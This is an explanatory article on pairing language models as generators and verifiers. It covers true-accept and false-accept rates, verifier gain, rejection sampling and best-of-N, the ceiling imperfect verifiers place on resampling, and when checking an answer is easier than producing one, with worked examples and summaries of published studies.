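# Assigning generator and verifier roles among multiple language models

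## Generators, verifiers and orchestrators

Some AI systems use one language model to produce an answer and another to check it before it reaches the user. Developers use this arrangement for code, mathematics and research reports. In Microsoft's Critique feature, for example, a GPT model writes a report and a Claude model reviews it. Anyone building such a system has to decide which model does which job and whether the checking is worth paying for.

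Suppose a user asks for a function called `median` that takes a list of numbers and returns the middle one, or the average of the two middle ones if the list has an even length. Model A writes code that sorts the list and always returns a single item from the middle. Model B reads the request and the code and answers "reject" because, given 1, 2, 3 and 4, the code returns 3 instead of 2.5.

Model A is the *generator*, which produces the output. Model B is the *verifier*, which judges the output without seeing a reference answer. The *orchestrator* is whatever sends the request to A, passes A's code to B and decides what to do with B's reply. For `median`, twenty lines of ordinary code would be enough. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) describes workflows like this, where the models have some freedom within each step but a developer fixes the order of the steps in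 advance. An orchestrator can also be a language model. In *TRINITY*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small one to choose, at each turn, which larger model to call and whether to call it as thinker, worker or verifier.

Generator and verifier are roles, and one model can fill both in two separate calls. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the generator a solver, and other groups call it a worker or executor. The verifier has to work without a reference answer, because a model given a known-good `median` function would only have to compare the generator's version with it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used problems with known answers, but they withheld those answers from the verifier, which wouldn't have them in daily use either, and used them only to grade its verdicts.

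### Verdicts, scores and critiques

The word "verification" covers three kinds of output. A *verdict* is a yes or no, as when B rejects the function. A *score* is a number, such as 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and is useful for ranking, even among functions that all earn a "yes". A *critique* is a written account of what is wrong, such as "for lists of even length the code returns one middle value instead of the average of two".

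One model can produce written reasoning, a verdict and a score. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason in writing about a solution and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it was correct. The score was the probability the model assigned to "Yes", averaged over 32 separately generated lines of reasoning. In one example, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both, and the solution gives the total as $8 instead of $16. An older type of verifier, which returns only a number, gave this solution 0.999. The new verifier identified the error while writing out the steps, and its averaged score was 0.0015. This example was hand-picked, but the group also found that verifiers with written reasoning selected correct solutions more often than verifiers that answered "Yes" or "No" directly.

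A verifier can give the wrong verdict even when its critique is right, or the right verdict with a wrong critique. In March 2026 Anthropic described a system in which one Claude model built web applications and another clicked through them, scored them on several criteria and wrote feedback. The work failed if it scored below the minimum on any criterion. In early runs the evaluator identified real faults, decided they were minor, and approved the work anyway. In the opposite case, B might correctly reject `median` but claim that it mishandles negative numbers, which it doesn't. A generator that followed that critique would fix nothing.

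### What the orchestrator does with the result

To filter, the orchestrator asks A for many versions of `median` and keeps the ones that B accepts, so it needs only verdicts from B. If B returns scores, the orchestrator can rank the versions and return the top one, which researchers call best-of-N. In *rejection sampling*, the orchestrator takes new functions from A one at a time until B accepts one. A real system also needs a rule for when B accepts nothing. Lu and colleagues allowed ten attempts and then kept the last. Zhou and colleagues drew 64 responses to each problem and used the generator's unfiltered accuracy when the verifier accepted none of them.

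In a revision, B's critique goes back to A, and A writes a new function, which may repair the fault or introduce another. Unlike filtering, which can only return something that A produced unaided, revision can return something that A produced with the help of B's critique. The success of revision therefore depends on how well A uses criticism as well as on how well B gives it.

If B accepts the function, the orchestrator returns it and ends the run. Anthropic advises developers to set a quality threshold and a maximum number of rounds in advance, because otherwise the evaluator can keep finding minor issues for the generator to fix well after quality has levelled off.

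The same mistake has different effects in each case. If B rejects a correct function, rejection sampling requires one more draw, while a revision loop sends working code back for unnecessary changes. If B accepts a wrong function and acceptance ends the run, the user receives the faulty code.

All this assumes that something acts on the verifier's output, and often nothing does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several models work on one task and act through tools such as web browsers. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In 31% of the runs, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. The sample includes only failed runs, so it omits errors that a system caught and repaired,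 and a Claude model did the annotation. Even so, adding a verifier to systems like these would help little unless the orchestrator also acted on its verdict.

### Reading the code and running it

Model B read the code. The orchestrator could instead have run it on the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and compared the result with 2.5. That is a mechanical check, which requires no judgement when it is run and gives the same result every time. It catches only the errors that the tests expose, so A's function would pass a test suite that contained only lists of odd length.

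*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) sensibly does not count a theorem prover (a program that checks formal proofs) as a model judge when it works alone, but a model that calls the prover and bases its assessment on the outcome can be one. By the same rule, a test suite alone is not a verifier in the sense used here, but a model that runs tests on `median`, reads the results and then accepts or rejects the code is a verifier with a tool.

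*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a hard-coded checker with a model judge on 120 desktop tasks that AI agents had attempted. Human annotators decided which attempts had succeeded. The checker, which reads the application's actual state, agreed with the annotators on 113 tasks. The model judge, which works from the agent's log and screenshots, agreed with them on 95. Many of the mistakes on such tasks are tiny on screen, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

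The comparison somewhat favors the checkers, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks whose results no program could fully check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly joins the right two boxes. The checkers also needed debugging. The group compared each checker's result with a model's assessment in 450 trial runs and traced 76 disagreements to faults in the checkers. Fixing these faults raised the checkers' agreement with the humans on the 120 tasks from about 85% to 94%, compared with 79% for the model judge. A reliable mechanical check is usually the better choice where one exists, and Anthropic gives the same advice about linters, which check code for style. Verifier models are most useful where such a check is missing, incomplete or would take too much work to write.

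### True-accept and false-accept rates

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake, and describing them takes two numbers. Suppose A writes 100 functions for 100 different requests, and 60 are correct according to a careful test suite that B never sees. B reads all 100. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function is correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
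| Function is wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The *true-accept rate* is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, here 54 out of 60, or 90%. The *false-accept rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. Many papers call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Some researchers, including Zhou and colleagues, report the true negative rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier rejects. It equals one minus the false-accept rate, here 75%.

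Accuracy alone is a poor substitute for the true-accept and false-accept rates, because verifiers with the same accuracy can make different errors. B is right about 84 of the 100 functions. So is a lenient verifier that accepts all 60 correct functions and 16 of the 40 wrong ones, which gives it a true-accept rate of 100% and a false-accept rate of 40%. A strict verifier that accepts 44 correct functions and no wrong ones is also right about 84, with rates of 73% and 0%. The strict verifier is much better if the accepted code ships straight to customers. The lenient one might be the better choice if the generator is slow and expensive and a human reviewer catches most bugs at the end.

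LLM code reviewers of 2026 mostly err on the strict side. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites RTLReview-Bench, a test by Mahmud in which twelve models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy circuit designs in the hardware language Verilog. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) covers a case very close to the `median` example. Five models judged short programs against a written specification without running any tests. They too rejected many correct programs, and more elaborate prompts made this worse. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, one model's false-accept rate fell to zero on two of the three sets of problems, apparently because the model had become quicker to reject everything. On the third set, several models let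 through more of the bugs.

Lu and colleagues define both rates for a particular generator, verifier and set of problems, and changing any of these can change the rates. For example, B might be excellent at catching A's mistakes but poor at catching another model's.

### From school arithmetic to software teams

The practice of training one model to check another's work developed in research on school mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used models from the GPT-3 family and a new set of 8,500 grade-school problems. They trained a generator briefly on the problems, drew 100 solutions from it for each training problem, and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a separate verifier on the marked solutions to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. At test time, the generator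 wrote 100 solutions to a new problem, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

With this method, models of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) slightly outperformed a single model of 175 billion parameters that answered without a verifier. Results improved with more candidate solutions up to about 400, then got worse. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wide enough search starts to find wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. The solutions used to train the verifier were marked by their final answer, so some that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as correct.

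Two years later, *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assigned the roles through separate prompts instead of training. It simulated a software company in which a single model, ChatGPT-3.5, played the chief executive, the programmer, the reviewer and the tester. The reviewer read the code, while the tester worked from the errors that came up when the program ran. A stage ended after two rounds without a change to the code, or after ten rounds of conversation.

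The share of programs that ran rose from 74% before the review stage to 81% after it, and to 88% after testing. When Qian and colleagues deleted the role descriptions from all the prompts, the share dropped to 58%. Not all of that difference can be attributed to the reviewer, because the programmer also lost its role description and began to write bare command-line programs. A program that runs also may not do what the user asked for. ChatDev showed that a developer could create a reviewer by writing a paragraph of instructions, with no training data, and most later systems work that way. By the end of 2024 the loop had the name "evaluator-optimizer", which Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, listed among the patterns in an Anthropic essay on building agents.

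### Which model should do which job

When a prompt is enough to make a model a verifier, any available model can take either role. Because models differ in skill, price and training, the builder has to decide which should generate, which should verify, and whether a separate verifier is worth its cost. Twelve models allow 144 pairings of generator and verifier, including those in which a model checks itself, and Lu and colleagues ran rejection sampling on all 144 pairings for one set of twelve. The builder also has to compare each pairing with the simpler option of spending the verifier's budget on a better generator or on more attempts by the same one.

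In an early study, Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier often told good solutions from bad by fairly coarse cues, which a small model can also detect. But they trained each verifier on 100 labelled solutions to each of thousands of problems, all from the generator it would check. The result may not carry over to an off-the-shelf model that is prompted to act as a reviewer without such training.

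Anthropic's evidence on the cost of its application builder comes from a handful of runs that one developer judged largely by eye. The first version, which used Claude Opus 4.5 and included a planning model as well as the evaluator, cost over 20 times as much as a single model working alone. The full system produced a playable game, whereas the game made with the single model's editor did not respond to the controls. With the next model, Opus 4.6, the generator could do more of the work reliably on its own, and the evaluator added unnecessary cost for that work. The evaluator still helped with harder parts. In a browser-based music program, it found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound.

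## How much a verifier adds to a generator

In the invented example of 100 functions, B accepted 64, and 54 of those were correct. The accepted functions were therefore correct 84% of the time, compared with 60% without B. Lu and colleagues call this difference, here 24 percentage points, the *verifier gain*. To calculate it, a builder needs the generator's accuracy and the verifier's true-accept and false-accept rates.

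Let *p* be the generator's accuracy, *t* the true-accept rate and *f* the false-accept rate. Of everything the generator writes, a share *pt* is correct and passes the verifier, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* is wrong and passes anyway. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct:

precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

verifier gain = precision − *p*

The relation is simpler in odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A generator with an accuracy of 0.6 has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Dividing the first share above by the second gives:

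odds that an accepted answer is correct = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *t*/*f*

The verifier multiplies the generator's odds of being correct by *t*/*f*, where *t* is the verifier's true-accept rate and *f* is its false-accept rate. Suppose the generator's accuracy is 0.6, *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3. The odds go from 1.5 to 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, which is a precision of 4.5/5.5, or 0.818. The verifier gain is 0.818 − 0.6, or about 22 percentage points.

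A verifier that accepts wrong answers as readily as correct ones leaves the odds that an accepted answer is correct unchanged, even if it accepts every correct answer. If it accepts wrong answers more readily, it makes the results worse. When a verifier already accepts most correct answers, lowering its false-accept rate usually helps more than raising its true-accept rate. In the example, raising the true-accept rate from 0.9 to 1 increases precision only from 0.818 to 0.833, while halving the false-accept rate increases it to 0.9. The strict verifier's lower false-accept rate also explains why 100% of the functions it accepts are correct, compared with 79% for the lenient verifier described earlier.

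The gain also depends on the generator. A verifier that triples the odds of a correct answer adds 27 percentage points to a generator with an accuracy of 0.37. It adds only 3 points at an accuracy of 0.95, where there are few errors to fix, and 9 points at 0.05, where there are few correct answers to find. A small gain can therefore mean a bad verifier or a good generator, so anyone choosing between pairs of models should compare their precision as well as their gain.

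Rejecting correct answers mostly slows sampling. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the average number of draws per accepted answer as one divided by the share of outputs that the verifier accepts. In the example, the verifier accepts 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66 of the outputs, so rejection sampling needs about 1.5 draws.

### Swapping the roles

Suppose a developer has a strong model and a weak one and wants to use each in one role. Having the weak model generate and the strong one verify can work better than the more intuitive reverse, as the invented numbers below illustrate.

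| | Strong generator, weak verifier | Weak generator, strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| True-accept rate | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| False-accept rate | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Odds after acceptance | 4 × 1.7 = 6.8 | 1.5 × 6.33 = 9.5 |
| Precision | 0.872 | 0.905 |
| Draws per accepted answer | 1.28 | 1.59 |

The weak generator starts 20 points behind and ends 3 points ahead, because the strong verifier multiplies the odds by more than six and the weak verifier by less than two. But the two arrangements would be about equal if the strong verifier's false-accept rate were only slightly higher, at 0.21 instead of 0.15.

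The swap also needs more draws. Each draw takes one call to each model in both arrangements, so if a model's calls cost the same in either role, an accepted answer costs 24% more after the swap. The swap could still be cheaper if the strong model is expensive and its verdicts are much shorter than its answers. If only one draw is allowed, the strong generator is better because it produces a correct answer that passes the verifier 68% of the time, compared with 57% for the weak one.

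Zhou and colleagues found a real case that resembles half of this swap. They kept GPT-4o as the verifier and compared two generators, Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B. Filtering shrank the gap between the two by 75.7%. They attribute this to the weaker model's errors being easier to detect. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if Gemma2-27B were the verifier instead.

A third option is to use the strong model for both jobs. With the strong verifier's rates from the table, precision would be 0.96. But those rates are for judging the weak model's answers, and the strong model may be much worse at catching its own mistakes. Lu and colleagues found that self-verification gave the smallest gains.

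### Easy and hard problems

The formula can badly overstate what rejection sampling achieves across a set of problems. Suppose a generator solves half the problems 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. Its average accuracy is 0.5, so its odds of being correct are 1. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, the formula predicts odds of 3 after verification, or a precision of 0.75.

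If the generator answers each problem repeatedly until the verifier accepts an answer, the odds of a correct answer on an easy problem rise from 99 to 297, and the accepted answer is correct 99.7% of the time. On a hard problem, the odds rise from 1/99 to 3/99, and the accepted answer is correct 2.9% of the time. Average accuracy is 51%, so the verifier has added about 1 percentage point instead of 25.

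Both figures are right, but they apply to different systems. A system that gives the generator one attempt at each problem, and leaves the problem unanswered if the verifier rejects that attempt, answers 60% of the problems and gets 75% of those right. Most of the improvement comes from declining to answer hard problems. A system that has to answer everything keeps sampling answers to the hard problems until the verifier accepts a wrong one. If *t* is greater than *f* and both are the same on every problem, averaging the accuracy first can overstate the result of sampling until acceptance but never understate it.

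Zhou and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the share of accepted answers that are correct for each problem, then averaging those shares across problems. This requires many answers per problem, whereas the pooled formula can work with one.

The problems in real benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one correct answer for 96% of the problems. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Models also tend to fail on the same problems, which limits how much a second generator helps. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B added 1.6 points, but would have added 5 if their failures were independent.

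A verifier's rates of accepting correct and wrong answers also vary between problems. Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight LLM judges on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to estimate how much a majority vote of nine judge calls would improve on a single call. With 64 candidate answers per question, the true improvement was 4.8 points. A forecast that allowed for differences in difficulty but used pooled verifier rates gave 10 points. The pooled rates did not reflect that the judges' acceptance of both correct and wrong answers changed with the difficulty of the question. A forecast based on each question's own answers and verdicts was within 0.2 points of the true improvement.

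### How Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain

Lu and colleagues studied 37 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their description of the setup lists only 33: 21 post-trained models and 12 base models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. (A base model has only learned to continue text, while post-training teaches it to follow instructions and, in newer families, to reason at length.) The other four, listed in the appendix, are base versions of Llama 3. Lu and colleagues ran them on all the benchmarks but left them out of the main analysis of post-training because these models did so poorly.

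Six of the nine benchmarks are existing question sets: GSM8K (school mathematics), AIME (competition mathematics), CSQA (common sense), GPQA, and the science and social science parts of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Lu and colleagues generated the other three themselves, with 1,000 problems each. In one, the model fills 12 empty cells in a Sudoku grid. In another, it multiplies two four-by-four matrices. In the third, 3SAT, it assigns true or false to each variable so that a list of logical conditions is satisfied.

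The prompt told each verifier that it was a teacher evaluating a student's answer, and asked it to reason step by step before deciding "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers sorted the results into self-, same-family and cross-family verification and averaged within each. They counted base and post-trained models as separate families, so a base Llama model checking a post-trained Llama model counts as cross-family. The four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model. Some cross-family pairs are therefore closely related, which matters for the later comparison of families.

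Lu and colleagues tested whether verifier gain predicts measured improvement, using the rejection sampling runs on 144 pairings mentioned earlier. The twelve models were the three smallest post-trained ones from each of four families. The researchers compared the improvement after up to ten attempts with the gain that the formula gave, averaging both over the benchmarks. The two correlated, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three, as expected, because the formula describes unlimited attempts. Builders can therefore estimate the gain from a single round of verdicts on labelled problems without running the full sampling experiment.

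But a correlation only shows whether pairs with a higher predicted gain tend to improve more. It would be just as strong if every prediction were twice the real improvement. Lu and colleagues define precision over a whole dataset and say that the accuracy of rejection sampling converges to it with unlimited draws. This is true for a single problem but, as the example of easy and hard problems shows, not necessarily for a mixed set. Verifier gain is reasonable for ranking pairs of models, but it is a poor predictor of the exact accuracy a pair will reach. The largest of the twelve models had 14 billion parameters, so the test is also weak evidence about pairs of frontier models.

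### Why more attempts stop helping

If a verifier never accepted a wrong answer, an orchestrator could keep sampling until the generator produced a correct one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) explains why this approach, which some hoped in 2024 would let cheap models match expensive ones, fails when the verifier is imperfect. For a given problem, each accepted answer has the same chance of being correct, whether it came on the first draw or the thousandth. More draws make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be correct. So if a strong model's single answers are correct more often than a weak model's accepted answers, no number of attempts will let the weak model catch up.

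The experiment used short programming tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. A program was accepted if it passed the benchmark's original unit tests, and counted as correct if it passed a much larger set of tests. The same arithmetic applies when the verifier is a model instead of unit tests. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

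Stroebl and colleagues then penalized wrong answers. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost some number of points, and finding no program that passed scored zero. When the penalty was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though there was no penalty for extra attempts. With a four-point penalty, returning a program that passes is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

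When the penalty for wrong answers was small, the best number of attempts was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family, than for others. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they had no evidence about how much harm a wrong program does in practice. Neither point affects whether there is a ceiling.

Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of a weak model's accepted programs were wrong. Iyengar later measured the false-accept rate on HumanEval, which is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and found that it rises with the generator's ability. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two studies measured different things. Both findings can be true because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs, even though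 the tests accept a larger share of them.

### Stricter thresholds and more judges

A test suite only passes or fails a program, so the ceiling on precision is fixed. If a verifier returns a score instead, the orchestrator can require a higher score for acceptance. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the true-accept rate in the first example from 0.9 to 0.5 and the false-accept rate from 0.3 to 0.05. Acceptance now multiplies the odds of correctness by 10 instead of 3. Precision rises from 0.82 to 0.94, and the average number of draws rises from 1.5 to 3.1.

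Dorner and colleagues showed that, for a single problem, accuracy approaches a limit set by *t*/*f* among the highest scores as the threshold rises. The limit is 100% if some correct answers score above every wrong one, and lower if the verifier also gives its top score to some wrong answers. As the number of answers grows, best-of-N approaches the same limit. Under a mild condition on the scores, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws, but it is harder to run in parallel and the number of draws varies from problem to problem.

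The limit also can't be predicted from a small trial. Results with a few draws depend on how the verifier treats its lowest-scoring answers, while results with many draws depend on how it treats its highest-scoring ones. Dorner and colleagues saw this on GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers when the system drew few answers, but a noticeable gap opened between them as it drew more. A builder who compared the two with only a couple of draws each would have chosen the cheaper Qwen3-4B without seeing that it does worse with many draws.

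Another option is to ask more judges and take the majority vote, but by the odds formula this helps only if *t*/*f* rises. In Iyengar's data for MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, going from one judge call to nine raised the true-accept rate from 0.931 to 0.955 and the false-accept rate from 0.507 to 0.534. The ratio fell slightly, and the share of problems answered correctly hardly changed. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers, and a majority vote can't correct those errors. On GPQA, the nine calls helped because the vote cut the false-accept rate by a quarter and raised the true-accept rate by 7%.

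### With a limited number of attempts

Precision describes a system that can keep drawing until something passes. If the orchestrator stops after *N* attempts and returns nothing when all of them fail, Iyengar's formula for the chance of returning a correct answer to a given problem is:

success = precision × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

Here *s* is the share of outputs that the verifier accepts. In the first example, with *s* at 0.66, success is 54% with one attempt, 72% with two and 81% with five. Without a verifier it would be 60%. With one attempt, the verifier lowers the success rate because it can only reject answers.

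The same thing happened with a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. The agent resolved 32.5% of the tasks with one attempt each, but 25.1% when a language model filtered its patches at a fixed threshold. Iyengar counts a missing answer as a failure, which is fair if the system works alone. If a developer takes over whenever the agent returns nothing, the filter might still be useful because it also removes bad patches.

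Some systems retry once when the verifier flags an answer, and return the second answer without checking it. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) derives the condition under which this raises accuracy. Let *R* be the share of flagged wrong answers that a retry corrects, and *D* the share of flagged correct answers that it makes wrong. More than *D*/(*R* + *D*) of the flagged answers must be wrong. For example, if retries correct 20% of the wrong answers and spoil 30% of the correct ones, more than 60% of the flagged answers must be wrong.

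Hegde tested retries on GSM8K with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a weak model from 2023. The error detector was a program that examined the model's written working. Of the answers it flagged, 87.6% were wrong, but no retry policy improved accuracy significantly. The model solved 27.8% of the problems at the first attempt. The ones it got wrong were harder for it, and a retry repaired only 12.3% of those answers, even though the system chose worked examples to suit the error. Hegde estimates that a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have gained only 5 points. A stronger model may repair more, so measuring the repair rate first would help a builder decide whether to spend money on a better detector.

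The best way to divide a budget between generating answers and checking them depends on the task, and rules of thumb can do badly. Iyengar compared several of them with a planner that first measures the generator and verifier on a small set of labelled problems. When each judge call cost as much as a new answer, always using nine calls fell 3.8 points short of the best plan on GPQA. Nine calls do improve the verdicts there, but they left less money for new answers. Always using a single call fell 2.6 points short on GPQA but only 0.1 on MATH-500. The best version of the planner came within 0.1 points of the best plan on both.

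Such measurements apply only to the generator that produced the answers. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, 16 of them passed wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more often than wrong answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed. A builder who upgrades the generator without adjusting the verifier's threshold may therefore accept a larger share of the generator's wrong answers than before.

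## Whether checking is easier than producing

A cheap verifier is worth using if checking an answer is easier than producing one. "Easier" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The claim that checking is easier than producing can mean three things. The first is that checking an answer takes less computation than finding it, whoever does the work. Jason Wei (2025) calls this asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The second is that a particular model may judge answers to a task better than it produces them. The difference between those two abilities is the *generation-verification gap*. The third is that a model learns to check a task sooner than it learns to do it.

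Whether a model checks answers better than it produces them doesn't depend only on how much computation each task takes. A completed Sudoku grid takes little computation to check, but a small model may still check it badly. A model may recognize the name of a minor politician that it can't recall, although neither task takes much computation.

Comparing a model's accuracy at generating and verifying also takes some care, because guessing can work much better for a verifier. A generator that guesses the prime factors of a large number is almost never right, while a verifier that flips a coin is right half the time. If 96% of the answers are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything is right 96% of the time without checking anything. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, allow for this by subtracting the score of a verifier that always gives the more common verdict.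 Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, use "generation-verification gap" for a different quantity, the rise in accuracy when a verifier filters a generator's answers, which is close to verifier gain. In most of their tests the model filters its own answers, so their gap can be zero even for a model that judges other answers well.

### The argument for a cheap verifier

The case for letting a weaker, cheaper model check a stronger one goes like this:

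1. The task has a shortcut, meaning a way to check an answer that takes less work than finding one.
2. The verifier uses the shortcut instead of solving the task again.
3. The shortcut exposes the errors that this particular generator makes.

So a model that is too weak to solve the task can still check the answers.

A verifier that has no shortcut, or doesn't use the one it has, must solve the task itself, which a weak model can't do. Even a verifier that uses a real shortcut can miss an error. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the example of 4 × 28 + 15 = 127. Checking the last digit quickly rules out 138, but the wrong answer 137 passes. How often such errors pass depends partly on how strong the generator is.

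### Tasks with and without a shortcut

In a four-by-four Sudoku, every row, column and two-by-two box must contain the numbers 1 to 4. A checker inspects these 12 groups and confirms that the given numbers are unchanged, while a solver may have to try several placements and undo them. In 3SAT, each condition involves at most three variables, and the checker substitutes the proposed values into each condition, stopping at the first one that fails. With 30 variables there are about a billion possible assignments, but checking one of them against 100 conditions takes at most 300 lookups.

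Computer scientists widely believe, though nobody has proved, that no program can solve all large puzzles of these kinds nearly as fast as a simple program can check a solution. That belief is about the hardest large puzzles, so we can infer little from it about a Sudoku with 12 empty cells, like those Lu and colleagues used, which may be easy to solve as well as to check.

The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published such a shortcut for checking matrix products in the 1970s, though Lu and colleagues write that none exists. To test whether C is the product of A and B, the checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies B by it, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times the same column. The two results always agree if C is correct and differ at least half the time if it is wrong, so a checker that tries ten random columns will miss a wrong product less than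 once in a thousand times.

Multiplying two matrices with a thousand rows and columns the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while one round of the test takes a million. For the four-by-four matrices in Lu and colleagues' benchmark, the figures are 64 and 16. Four rounds of the test therefore take as many multiplications as computing the full product, and may still miss one wrong product in 16. So their statement is wrong in general but nearly right for the problems they used.

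Checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as producing it. A model that checks whether Canberra is the capital of Australia needs the same fact as a model that answers the question. With a search tool, checking can be easier than producing. Jason Wei's example is BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers can take visits to hundreds of websites to find, but a search can quickly confirm whether a proposed answer fits the description.

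Checking a long prose proof is easier than writing one in some ways but not others. The verifier follows steps that have already been found. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work in which even shallow versions of the transformer, the type of network behind language models, can often carry out verification, while planning and writing a long solution is computationally harder. But where a proof has "clearly" or "similarly" in place of an argument, the verifier must produce the missing argument itself. Length also makes checking harder. If a verifier wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, each independently of the others, it will reject 39% of correct 50-step proofs, and it still has to notice the one bad step in a wrong proof.

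A formal proof avoids this, because a program such as Lean checks every step mechanically. The generator has to do the extra work of writing out each step in the program's language. A model verifier then only has to judge whether the formal statement matches what the user asked, since the software will also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

For some tasks, checking an answer is as hard as producing it, or harder. Jason Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but testing whether it is healthy would take years. Wei also argues that people can make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance. Someone still has to do that work before the checking starts.

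### Results by type of task

In an early test, GPT-4o was much better at checking factorizations than at finding them. *Networks of Networks* (Davis, Hanin and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on products of two three-digit primes, which are laborious to factor, though checking a proposed pair of factors takes only one multiplication. GPT-4o found the factors 3.7% of the time, but it judged proposed factorizations correctly 90% of the time, accepting 97% of the correct ones and 10% of the incorrect ones.

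Davis and colleagues then ran rejection sampling with GPT-4o in both roles and ten attempts per number. They report that accuracy rose to 36.6%, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Ten independent attempts, each with a 3.7% chance of being correct, would include a correct factorization for at most 31% of the numbers, and a judge with those acceptance rates would return a correct one for about 21%. GPT-4o was clearly much better at judging than at factoring, but the size of the reported improvement is doubtful.

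The same group tried the method on MMLU with GPT-4-Turbo in both roles and three answers per question. Overall accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.0%, but the improvement varied greatly by subject:

| MMLU subject | One call | Three answers and a judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra | 72.1% | 80.8% | +8.8 |
| Formal logic | 68.3% | 77.0% | +8.7 |
| High school physics | 77.9% | 84.8% | +6.9 |
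| College chemistry | 65.7% | 66.0% | +0.3 |
| World religions | 86.4% | 86.6% | +0.2 |
| High school geography | 93.3% | 92.9% | −0.3 |

Davis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difference between reasoning and factual knowledge. Geography may have had too few errors left to fix, but chemistry had plenty and still gained almost nothing. The figures for individual subjects are rough because some subjects have few questions. Electrical engineering, which gained 6 points, has 145 questions. When only one of the three answers to an electrical engineering question was correct, the judge picked the correct answer 56% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice.

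Lu and colleagues found a similar split in 2025 with open models. On Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and AIME, verifier accuracy was high relative to generator accuracy, and verifier gain was higher in self-, same-family and cross-family verification. Gain was lower on matrix multiplication, CSQA, GPQA and both parts of MMLU. Lu and colleagues explain that checking an answer to a knowledge question takes essentially the same knowledge as producing one.

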